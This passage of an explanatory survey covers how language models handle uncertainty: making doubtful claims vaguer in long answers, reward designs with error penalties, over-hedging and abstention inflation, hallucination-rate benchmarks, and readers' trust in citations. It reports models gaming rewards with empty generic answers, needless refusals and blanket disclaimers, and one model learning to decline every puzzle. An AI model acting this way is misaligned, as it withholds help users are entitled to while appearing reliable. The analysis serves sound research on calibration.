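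A generic answer, such as "an author" when someone asks who wrote a book, is useless to the reader. It wins under this rule because the rule ranks any true statement above any error and sets no minimum for informativeness, a condition that Ackerman and Goldsmith had to add to their account of human memory. A model can therefore do well by saying almost nothing, and the ties suggest that Qwen partly did. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 20.3% to 52.8%, but for 19.2% of the questions its answer was no more specific than the generic one, so more than half of the gain came from answers that told the reader nothing new.

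The formula for dates and places would not reward "an author", because an answer that rules out no possibilities scores 0, the same as declining. But the researchers could not apply it to authors or spouses, which have no fixed levels at which to count the remaining possibilities. A simpler remedy would be to treat an answer as an abstention if someone could have written it from the form of the question alone. Yona and colleagues used this test to find trivial entries when they checked GRANOLA-EQ by hand, and a judge model could apply it during training. The test would catch "an author" but accept "a French author", the answer the LFM gave after training when asked who wrote Voltaire's *Henriade*, which it had previously attributed to Jean Racine.

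## Making uncertain details vaguer in long answers

A model that is unsure of an exact date can give just the year, but a long answer mixes many details the model is sure of with others it is not. Suppose a biography makes 40 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, only about 13% of such biographies will be free of errors. A model that withheld every biography containing a mistake would withhold most of them, even though nearly all their claims are right.

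Deleting only the doubtful claims keeps much more of the answer, but it also discards the parts of those claims to which the model assigns high confidence. Two methods from 2026 make each doubtful claim vaguer instead. Like the earlier deletion method, they edit an answer after the model has written it.

### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes how to delete claims until a chosen share of answers contains no errors. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then answers the same question five more times, and each claim is scored by how many of those answers support it. A program deletes the claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into prose.

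The threshold comes from answers that the researchers checked by hand. For each one, a program finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning that no false claim survives at that threshold or any higher one. Suppose there are 49 checked answers, and the aim is for 80% of edited answers to be free of errors. The program sorts the 49 safe thresholds and uses the 40th from the bottom. A new answer has its own lowest safe threshold, which is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance, or 80%, of being no higher than the threshold in use. With *n* checked answers and an accepted failure rate α, the program uses the threshold in position

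(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This technique, called conformal prediction, works no matter how poor the scores are. But with poor scores the program has to delete more claims, and an answer with no claims left counts as free of errors. One edited biography of a Colombian high jumper contained only an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine.

The researchers checked 50 answers for each of three tasks. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the program deleted around half the claims. Like the guarantee of Jiang and colleagues, this guarantee holds only on average and for similar questions, so the share could be much lower for obscure people than for famous ones. The guarantee also depends on which answers the researchers happened to check.

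The proof also covers making claims vaguer, which Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate with increasingly vague statements of Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. But their program can only delete claims. It removed the day, year and city of birth from GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy.

### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Goren and colleagues call their method Selective Abstraction. It has six steps:

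1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. The model gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a ladder of vaguer versions, each implied by the one before. "Born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The last step of every ladder is deletion.
4. The model scores each version, with the original claim's score in view.
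5. A program keeps the most precise version that scores above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does.
6. The model turns the remaining claims back into continuous text.

Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 40 to Valdorf dying on 14 March 1871, 55 to March 1871, 93 to 1871 and 97 to the 1870s. The edited text states the year if the threshold is 75, but only the decade if it is 95.

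The table shows part of a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, before and after editing.

| | Unedited | Threshold 75 | Threshold 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 4 August 1899 in St. Paul | 1890s in St. Paul | 1890s |
| Death | 11 August 1993, aged 94 | Unchanged | "an older adult" |
| Oscars for *The Philadelphia Story* | Nominated for directing, won for screenplay | Nominated for directing | Film not named |
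| Claims without support | 70% | 38% | 17% |
| Information kept | 100% | 68% | 18% |

Cukor was born in New York in July 1899 and died in January 1983. The lower threshold corrects the date of birth by making it vaguer and removes an Oscar that Cukor did not win. It leaves the wrong birthplace and date of death because the model was confident of both. The higher threshold removes these two errors, but it also removes almost everything else a reader might want to know.

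### Weighing errors against lost information

Goren and colleagues define the risk of a text as the share of its claims that Wikipedia does not support:

risk = 1 − (supported claims / all claims).

They measure a claim's information by how far it narrows down who or what it could describe:

information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind).

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore contains 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" contains none. Coverage is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the original. The information estimate for any single claim is rough. In a check of 500 claims, these estimates differed by 0.135 on average from those an AI agent made by searching the web.

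Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The table compares the areas, multiplied by 100, for Selective Abstraction and for deleting claims based on the same confidence scores. The LongFact sample has 76 questions about objects in many fields.

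| | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, Selective Abstraction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, Selective Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Making uncertain details vaguer worked better than deleting them for all five models, on both biographies and LongFact. The average relative gain was about 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, and the largest was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

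A simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once without a ladder, came close to Selective Abstraction. Selective Abstraction's area was only 7–8% smaller on average, and slightly larger for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting doubtful claims one at a time. Telling the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty worked much less well. For the same amount of information, the error rate was about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

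A better curve does not guarantee a more useful answer. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 compare 100 edited answers with the originals without telling it which was which. It preferred the edited answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, and called the rest ties. But for GPT-5.2's answers, it preferred the original 12 times and the edited version 3 times. In many of those cases, the two versions were about equally correct and the original was more detailed. GPT-5.2 also had the largest relative gain over deletion, so the 35.61% figure is a poor guide to whether readers would want the editing.

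The editing also takes time. On ten biographies, it increased the time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b.

### Keep, coarsen or omit

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, compositional selective specificity (CSS), in which the model writes only one vaguer version of each claim. CSS also scores claims by how well the available evidence supports them, whereas Selective Abstraction uses the model's confidence. If the documents show that two parties signed an agreement in Geneva but do not give the year, CSS should remove the year and keep the city, even if the model learned the year in training.

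A program then keeps the original claim if that claim's score reaches the fine threshold (0.78 by default). Otherwise, it uses the vaguer version if that version's score reaches the coarse threshold (0.58 by default). If neither version qualifies, the program omits the claim.

Here is an invented draft: "Valdorf was a botanist who studied in Uppsala. She described forty mosses, and her herbarium went to Berlin in 1880. She died on 14 March 1871."

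| Original claim | Score | Vaguer version | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist. | 0.98 | She was a scientist. | 0.99 | Keep |
| She studied in Uppsala. | 0.85 | She studied in Sweden. | 0.90 | Keep |
| She described forty mosses. | 0.55 | She described several mosses. | 0.88 | Coarsen |
| Her herbarium went to Berlin in 1880. | 0.35 | Her herbarium went to Germany. | 0.50 | Omit |
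| She died on 14 March 1871. | 0.70 | She died in 1871. | 0.95 | Coarsen |

The edited text reads: "Valdorf was a botanist who studied in Uppsala and described several mosses. She died in 1871." Deletion with the fine threshold would leave only the draft's first sentence.

Huang and colleagues judge the result with a utility score:

utility = (supported original claims + 0.6 × supported vaguer claims − unsupported claims) / all claims in the draft.

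Suppose the evidence supports every claim in the edited text but none of the three original claims that the program changed or omitted. The draft then scores (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2, deletion scores 2/5 = 0.4, and CSS scores (2 + 0.6 × 2)/5 = 0.64.

This formula gives every supported vaguer claim 0.6, so "She died in 1871" and "She died in the nineteenth century" earn equal credit. The score therefore does not measure whether an editor makes claims vaguer than necessary. Selective Abstraction's information measure would distinguish the two claims.

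The default thresholds may not suit a particular system, so Huang and colleagues also calibrate them. A program uses a separate set of answers with known support to pick the pair of thresholds with the highest utility. It considers only pairs for which a statistical test gives 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the remaining claims lack support. They present this as a cautious rule rather than a full guarantee, because the program uses the same answers to compare many pairs.

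### Why the gain over deletion was small

The main test used GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions. These answers contained 11,705 claims. In the table, "specificity kept" counts a claim left unchanged as 1 and a claim made vaguer as 0.6, whether or not the evidence supports it.

| | Remaining claims with support | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
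| Refusing whole answers | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Deleting claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| CSS, default thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| CSS, calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
| CSS, perfect scores | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

Calibrated CSS removed most of the unsupported claims and kept 94% of the specificity, compared with 63% for refusing whole answers. But its utility was only 0.011 higher than that of plain deletion.

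The totals in the table show why. They imply that calibrated CSS coarsened only about 260 claims. Apart from those, it kept almost exactly as many claims as deletion did. About 900 of the original claims lacked support, and the evidence supported the vaguer version of only about 250 of these. Even with perfect scores, coarsening could therefore add only about 0.013 to the utility of perfect deletion. A longer ladder might have saved more claims, but some errors, such as the invented finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%, have no true vaguer version.

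The choice of thresholds mattered more. With the default thresholds, the program made about 2,100 claims vaguer, more than twice the number that lacked support. Calibration corrected this and raised utility from 0.852 to 0.913. In three smaller tests, which included questions from HotpotQA and answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, calibration also kept much more detail but slightly reduced accuracy.

### Where the editing can fail

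Both methods depend on the model's ability to split an answer into claims, write vaguer versions of them and put the text back together. Goren and colleagues checked these stages and found few problems. Of 582 vaguer versions, 96.2% were less specific than the version before and followed from it. When the models rebuilt 500 texts, they fully preserved 95.6% of the selected claims and distorted 0.2%. In ten biographies with 619 claims, editing one claim left another unclear in four cases.

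The confidence scores are a bigger weakness. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74. That was better than two alternatives based on word probabilities, but many wrong claims still received higher confidence scores than right ones.

Coarsening can also hide how unreliable a model is. The strictest editing cut the share of unsupported claims in Cukor's biography from 70% to 17%, but the model knew no more about Cukor. A reader who sees only the edited text can't tell that the model got most of the details wrong, whereas "probably" would at least show some doubt. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make weak systems appear trustworthy, and want developers to report how much detail remains along with accuracy. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers when a system has made claims vaguer, at least in high-stakes uses.

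### Training the behaviour into the model

No published study appears to have trained a model to choose how precise each detail should be as it writes a long answer. Ellinger and Groh, who trained models to do this for short questions, noted in November 2026 that existing methods mainly make answers less precise after the model has written them.

Jiang and colleagues also used a separate editor, a model they trained to rewrite claims from biographies. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it gave only the year when the instruction called for moderate confidence. When the instruction called for higher confidence, it wrote that Díaz was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is useless to the reader and does not follow from the original claim.

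CURE, the method by Liu and Wang, comes closer because its model can list a vaguer claim beside a specific one. But CURE's accuracy reward is the same for every true claim, so it doesn't train the model to prefer "1871" to "the nineteenth century".

Reinforcement learning on long answers can instead teach a model to leave things out. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if a judge model found support for every claim in it and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 points if the answer contained little information. An answer with a single wrong date therefore lost the whole point, and the model could avoid this as easily by deleting the date as by giving only the year.

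After this training, Qwen3-4B made 14.7 claims per LongFact answer instead of 22.6. Judging by the reported accuracy, it dropped about two false claims and six true ones per answer. On biographies, where it had made far more errors, the model dropped about ten false claims per answer and gained about one true one. The model may also have made some details vaguer, but the researchers counted claims without measuring how precise they were.

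Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of detail by rewarding answers with more claims. The answers became longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of the versions tested. The number of claims is also a poor measure of detail, because a model can increase it by adding vague statements. A reward based on the information in each supported claim, as Goren and colleagues measure it, would score "1871" higher than "the nineteenth century" and give no points for an unsupported day.

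A simpler approach would be to fine-tune a model on its own answers after Selective Abstraction has edited them, much as Ellinger and Groh did with short answers. This would avoid the time spent editing each answer, but the model would learn a fixed level of caution, whereas a developer can change Selective Abstraction's threshold at any time.

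## Hedging so much that answers become useless

Training a model to be more cautious can make it too cautious. A model over-hedges when it expresses more doubt, or gives less detail, than its knowledge warrants. Suppose that Henrike Valdorf, the invented botanist, died in 1871 and a model gives that year every time someone asks. Each answer in the table over-hedges, yet each could get the highest score under a badly chosen reward.

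| Form | Example | Reward that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "Valdorf died in 1871. I can make mistakes, so please check everything," with the same warning on every answer | An error costs nothing if the answer contains a hedge |
| Hedge on a known fact | "Valdorf may have died in 1871." | Full confidence gains little when right and loses a lot when wrong |
| Needless refusal | "I can't give reliable dates for historical people." | Errors cost a lot and omissions cost nothing |
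| True but empty statement | "Valdorf died some time ago." | Every true statement earns the same |

### When over-hedging pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, hedged or not, a plain error loses 1, and a hedged error scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, stating it plainly earns 2*p* − 1 on average and hedging it earns *p*. Hedging is better whenever *p* is below 1, so the model maximises its score by putting a disclaimer on everything. A developer could accidentally create this reward by penalising only confident errors, which Yona and colleagues define as hallucinations.

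The LoVeC reward mildly favours hedging known facts, because a model that is 98% sure of a sentence gets a higher expected reward for rating its confidence 9 instead of 10.

When the penalty for an error is high enough, a model scores better by declining to answer. With a 30-point penalty, this is true even if the model is 95% sure of a botanist's year of death. Declining counts as over-hedging only if the penalty is larger than the harm of an error justifies. Thirty points might be fair for a wrong drug dose, but it is far too high for a wrong year of death.

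Scoring a model only on the share of its claims that are true has a similar effect, even without an explicit penalty. Take a biography with twenty claims that are each 99% likely to be true and twenty that are each 80% likely. Dropping the less certain twenty raises the expected accuracy from 89.5% to 99% but discards about sixteen true claims. Uninformative statements can also score well, as the answer "an author" did in Ellinger and Groh's comparison.

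### Abstaining because the option is there

The wording of a question can also make a model abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three of the smaller commercial models logic problems, each with some facts and a conclusion to judge true or false. They repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. Abstention rose, an effect the researchers call "abstention inflation".

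The table shows the results in percent for FLD (artificial logic problems) and FOLIO (logic problems that people wrote in everyday language).

| Model and problems | Correct, two options | Correct, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
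| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose the new word almost as often, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. But adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four options had little effect, with the models choosing it for at most 7.4% of the questions.

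Much of the large fall in accuracy on the logic problems could be the loss of lucky guesses. A model that can't solve a true-or-false problem still has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. If GPT-5.4-nano could solve 24% of the FLD problems and guessed the rest, it would get 62% right with two options, and 24% if it chose "Unknown" instead of guessing. Its actual results were 61.9% and 23.2%. The same calculation comes within four percentage points of the actual results for all three models on both sets.

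The models sometimes abstained on problems they could solve. When Ling and colleagues reran all the problems on which the models had abstained, this time without that option, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could perhaps solve a third of these problems. An automated analysis of the models' reasoning showed that they had reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of the cases where their final answer was "Unknown".

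Whether the models were too cautious overall depends on the penalty for an error. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5.4-nano scores about 24 points per hundred FLD problems without the extra option and 16 with it. With a 3-point penalty, it scores −52 without the option and 1 with it.

When asked whether they had abstained because they could not solve the problem or because it had no definite answer, the models also wrongly gave the second reason in 94.6–100% of cases. A user would therefore be told that the problem had no definite answer instead of "I don't know". However, the original datasets use "Unknown" as the correct label for some other problems, where the facts don't settle the conclusion, so the models may have been giving it as an answer rather than abstaining.

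Ling and colleagues trace the effect to fine-tuning on example answers. Some examples teach a model to abstain when a question has no answer and others when it is too hard, but both kinds use the same words to abstain. In Google's Gemma 4 family, fine-tuning made the smaller models choose "Unknown" more often, but the difference largely disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The leading commercial models may therefore be much less prone to the effect than GPT-5.4-nano.

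Adding a warning to a question may matter less than adding an extra answer option. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings about missing or ambiguous clinical details to 500 medical multiple-choice questions without changing the details themselves. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. Its stated confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy, which is a mild form of over-hedging.

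### Training with a price on errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested how a model's caution changes with the penalty for errors during training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests as a training reward. If an error loses λ points, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10.

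The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for each penalty. The table shows the results on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

| Penalty for an error | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model made five fewer errors per hundred problems and lost only one correct answer. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but also about 25 correct answers, or about seven for each error avoided. The more cautious model is therefore better only if an error does more harm than seven correct answers do good.

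A very high penalty for errors can stop a model from answering at all. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With a penalty of 20 points per error, it learned to reply "I don't know" to every puzzle, which earns 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 did better even when it lost 20 points per error, averaging 0.56 points per puzzle.

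The model with the penalty of 10 almost failed in the same way. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles around training step 80, but only 10% by step 300. The model with the penalty of 20 probably failed to recover because its training method, a version of GRPO, provides no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to recover answers lost to caution. They gave each MATH problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever a model declined to answer. With four models, this gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong answers. The single model trained with a penalty of 1 did almost as well on this test.

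### Penalties that models ignore

Stating the penalty in the prompt is easier than training a model for each penalty, but it has much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models of the time prompts that stated penalties of up to 100 points for errors. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the confidence they state. They told models the penalty for an error, from 0.1 to 100 points, let them answer or abstain, and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The models answered almost everything at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

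The mismatch was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, yet only 19% of its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its own confidence and the penalty.

The researchers then had a program decide whether to answer, based on the model's stated confidence. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to just below 0, and the other nine models also improved. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that their own decisions had not reflected. But all ten still scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. When questions are this hard and errors are penalized this heavily, the best policy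 is to decline every question, so a high score does not show that a model is useful.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kalai and colleagues, who found that GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when told that errors carried no penalty. The type of question may explain the difference. Kalai and colleagues asked for short facts, and a model may notice more easily that it doesn't recognise a name than that its reasoning contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues also tested models from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to a stated penalty.

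### Why a low guess rate is not enough

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, it gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, still has no penalty for refusing. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

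wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

If a model's error rate is its wrong answers divided by its wrong answers plus the questions it declines, over-hedging can lower the rate without preventing any errors. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it then also declines 20 of the questions it had been getting right, it still makes 20 errors, but the rate falls to 20 out of 60, or 33%.

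A low rate therefore has to be read alongside the model's accuracy. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports October results for two Google models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the November rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows what these results imply per 100 questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined |
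|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | probably 68 or more | at most about 19 | at most about 13 |

Opus's accuracy follows from its net score of 48 (correct answers minus wrong ones). The firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, which suggests that Astra scored at least 68%, the score of the older Claude Fable 5.1.

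Opus gives about 17 more correct answers than Argon and 15 more wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 point per error, they have nearly equal net scores of 48 and 46. With a penalty of 3 points, Argon would score about 42 and Opus 13. Carbon scores higher than both under either penalty, and Argon overtakes it only when the penalty reaches about 4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest guess rate of the four but probably also the most correct answers, so it would be the best choice if there were no penalty for errors.

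It is unclear whether Argon declines questions it could answer. On the previous version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon's accuracy was 50%, 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older model that is much weaker overall. Argon may have withheld some correct answers, or the older model may have made more lucky guesses. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on that version and 4% on the revised one, so rates from different versions are not comparable.

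At the extreme, an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with a rate of 1%. A model of that size cannot know most of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it didn't know.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Both companies tell their models in writing not to hedge too much. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions rank five outcomes from best to worst: "confident right answer", "hedged right answer", "no answer", "hedged wrong answer" and "confident wrong answer". Under this ranking, adding a disclaimer to every answer is a poor policy because hedging lowers the rank of a right answer.

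The ranking does not determine how sure a model must be before it hedges or answers plainly, because it gives the order of the outcomes but not how much better each is than the next. Suppose a plain correct answer earns 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.75, declining 0, a hedged error −0.5 and a plain error −1. A model should then decline if its chance of being right is below 40%, hedge between 40% and 67%, and answer plainly above that. If a hedged error loses only 0.1 points, the range for hedging widens to 12–78%. OpenAI's models could therefore hedge a lot or a little and still follow the same ranking.

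Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, which names "needless caveats" among the faults of an overcautious model. It also treats unhelpfulness as a real cost, which the rewards that encourage refusal leave out. If declining a question costs *r* points and an error costs λ, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above

(λ − *r*) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 3, the confidence threshold for answering is 75% if declining scores zero and 65% if declining loses 0.4 points. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest penalising unnecessary abstention in future versions of their method.

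### Comparing the remedies

Scoring how much detail an answer retains is the most direct remedy for empty statements and refusals. Goren and colleagues' information measure does this but does not detect blanket disclaimers, because adding one removes no detail. A developer who combines detail and errors in one score must also decide how much detail makes up for one error. Huang and colleagues' utility formula, for example, subtracts as much for an unsupported claim as it adds for a supported one, which would be far too lenient for medical advice.

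Fixing the error rate first avoids that choice. A developer picks an acceptable rate, adjusts each model's threshold to meet it, and compares how many correct answers or how much detail remains. A model then cannot score better just by being more cautious. This would settle the comparison between Opus and Carbon. If Opus withheld its least certain answers until only 5 in 100 were wrong, it might have more or fewer than Carbon's 58 correct answers left. We cannot tell which from the published figures, because they cover only one level of caution for each model. The result depends on how well Opus's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since a model that separates them poorly must withhold many right answers to avoid a few errors.

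The error rate can be measured as a share of all questions or only of those answered, and the two measures can lead to different choices. On MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 10 was wrong on 2.8% of all problems but on 4.2% of those it answered. A model can lower the first figure by declining more questions, so it can meet an error target without becoming more reliable.

Neither remedy shows whether a model hedged something it knew. To test for that, a developer can ask each question several times, keep those the model reliably answers correctly, and count how many of them it hedges, declines or answers vaguely in ordinary use. This detects all four forms of over-hedging. *UNCLE* uses a similar test for long answers, and found that after training, Llama 3 stopped stating some details it knew. The test needs a strict standard for what the model knows, especially when guessing is easy.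 Five correct replies to a request for someone's birthday are strong evidence that the model knows it, but a single correct reply to a true-or-false question could easily be a guess.

Such a test should also include questions the model cannot answer. Otherwise a model that asserts everything would get a perfect score.

Letting users set the threshold addresses a separate problem, that no single level of caution suits everyone, but it is hard to get the model to follow the setting. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a different penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. Training with a fixed penalty equal to the average of the stated ones worked slightly better.

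A more reliable design has the model give a confidence for each claim and lets a program decide how to use it, as CURE and Selective Abstraction do. Results from Wang and colleagues support this, since their program used the models' stated confidence better than the models did. This design still requires the confidence to be reasonably well calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 89%, with a calibration error of 0.50, so a user who set the threshold at 90% would still have received many wrong answers.

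## How readers respond to sources and confidence marks

Even a well-calibrated confidence mark is useful only if it changes what a reader believes or does. Suppose a model writes that Henrike Valdorf, a botanist invented for this example, died in 1871, and cites an obituary. The citation might make a reader trust the answer more, believe the right year, or open the obituary. Many experiments measure only trust, which can rise while the reader's belief becomes less accurate. This could happen if the obituary is about someone else with the same name, and the reader would discover the mistake only by checking it.

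### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links that Google returned for the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

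Readers trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. Random citations raised trust less than valid ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Even the "valid" citations may not have supported the answers, because the program searched for links after the chatbot had written its answer, and the researchers do not report checking that the pages supported it.

Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the link's address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did this at least once, but only for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. People trusted the answers they checked less. When the citations they checked were random, trust averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. That difference could be due to chance. Random citations seem to stop raising trust once someone checks them, although the sample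 is small. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

In a larger experiment, people did not distinguish good citations from bad ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans AI-written answers from Google on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether all the links were valid or some were broken or invented. The random links in the smaller study came from unrelated questions, so readers could tell from the addresses that they were irrelevant, while an invented reference on the right subject is harder to spot.

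### Sources and correct answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people ended up believing the right answer, which neither experiment above did. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, three links or both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta was wrong. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

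| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but more than two thirds of people still gave the wrong answer when Theta did. Sources also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were wrong.

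Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. More careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also unusually helpful because they tended to contain the right answer even when Theta was wrong. A page that repeated Theta's mistake, like the Red Bull page that GopherCite quoted, would have seemed to confirm it.

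Some people caught errors without opening any sources. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it did not.

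### What readers think "85% confident" means

In October 2026, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, reported on interviews with eight chatbot users, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. The people they interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted confidence in different ways:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
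- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked its answer

Several people switched between meanings during the interview. The meaning they choose matters because someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked its answer has little reason to check it again. None of these meanings matches faithful uncertainty, which is based on how consistently the model repeats a claim, so a developer who displays a faithful uncertainty score would have to explain it.

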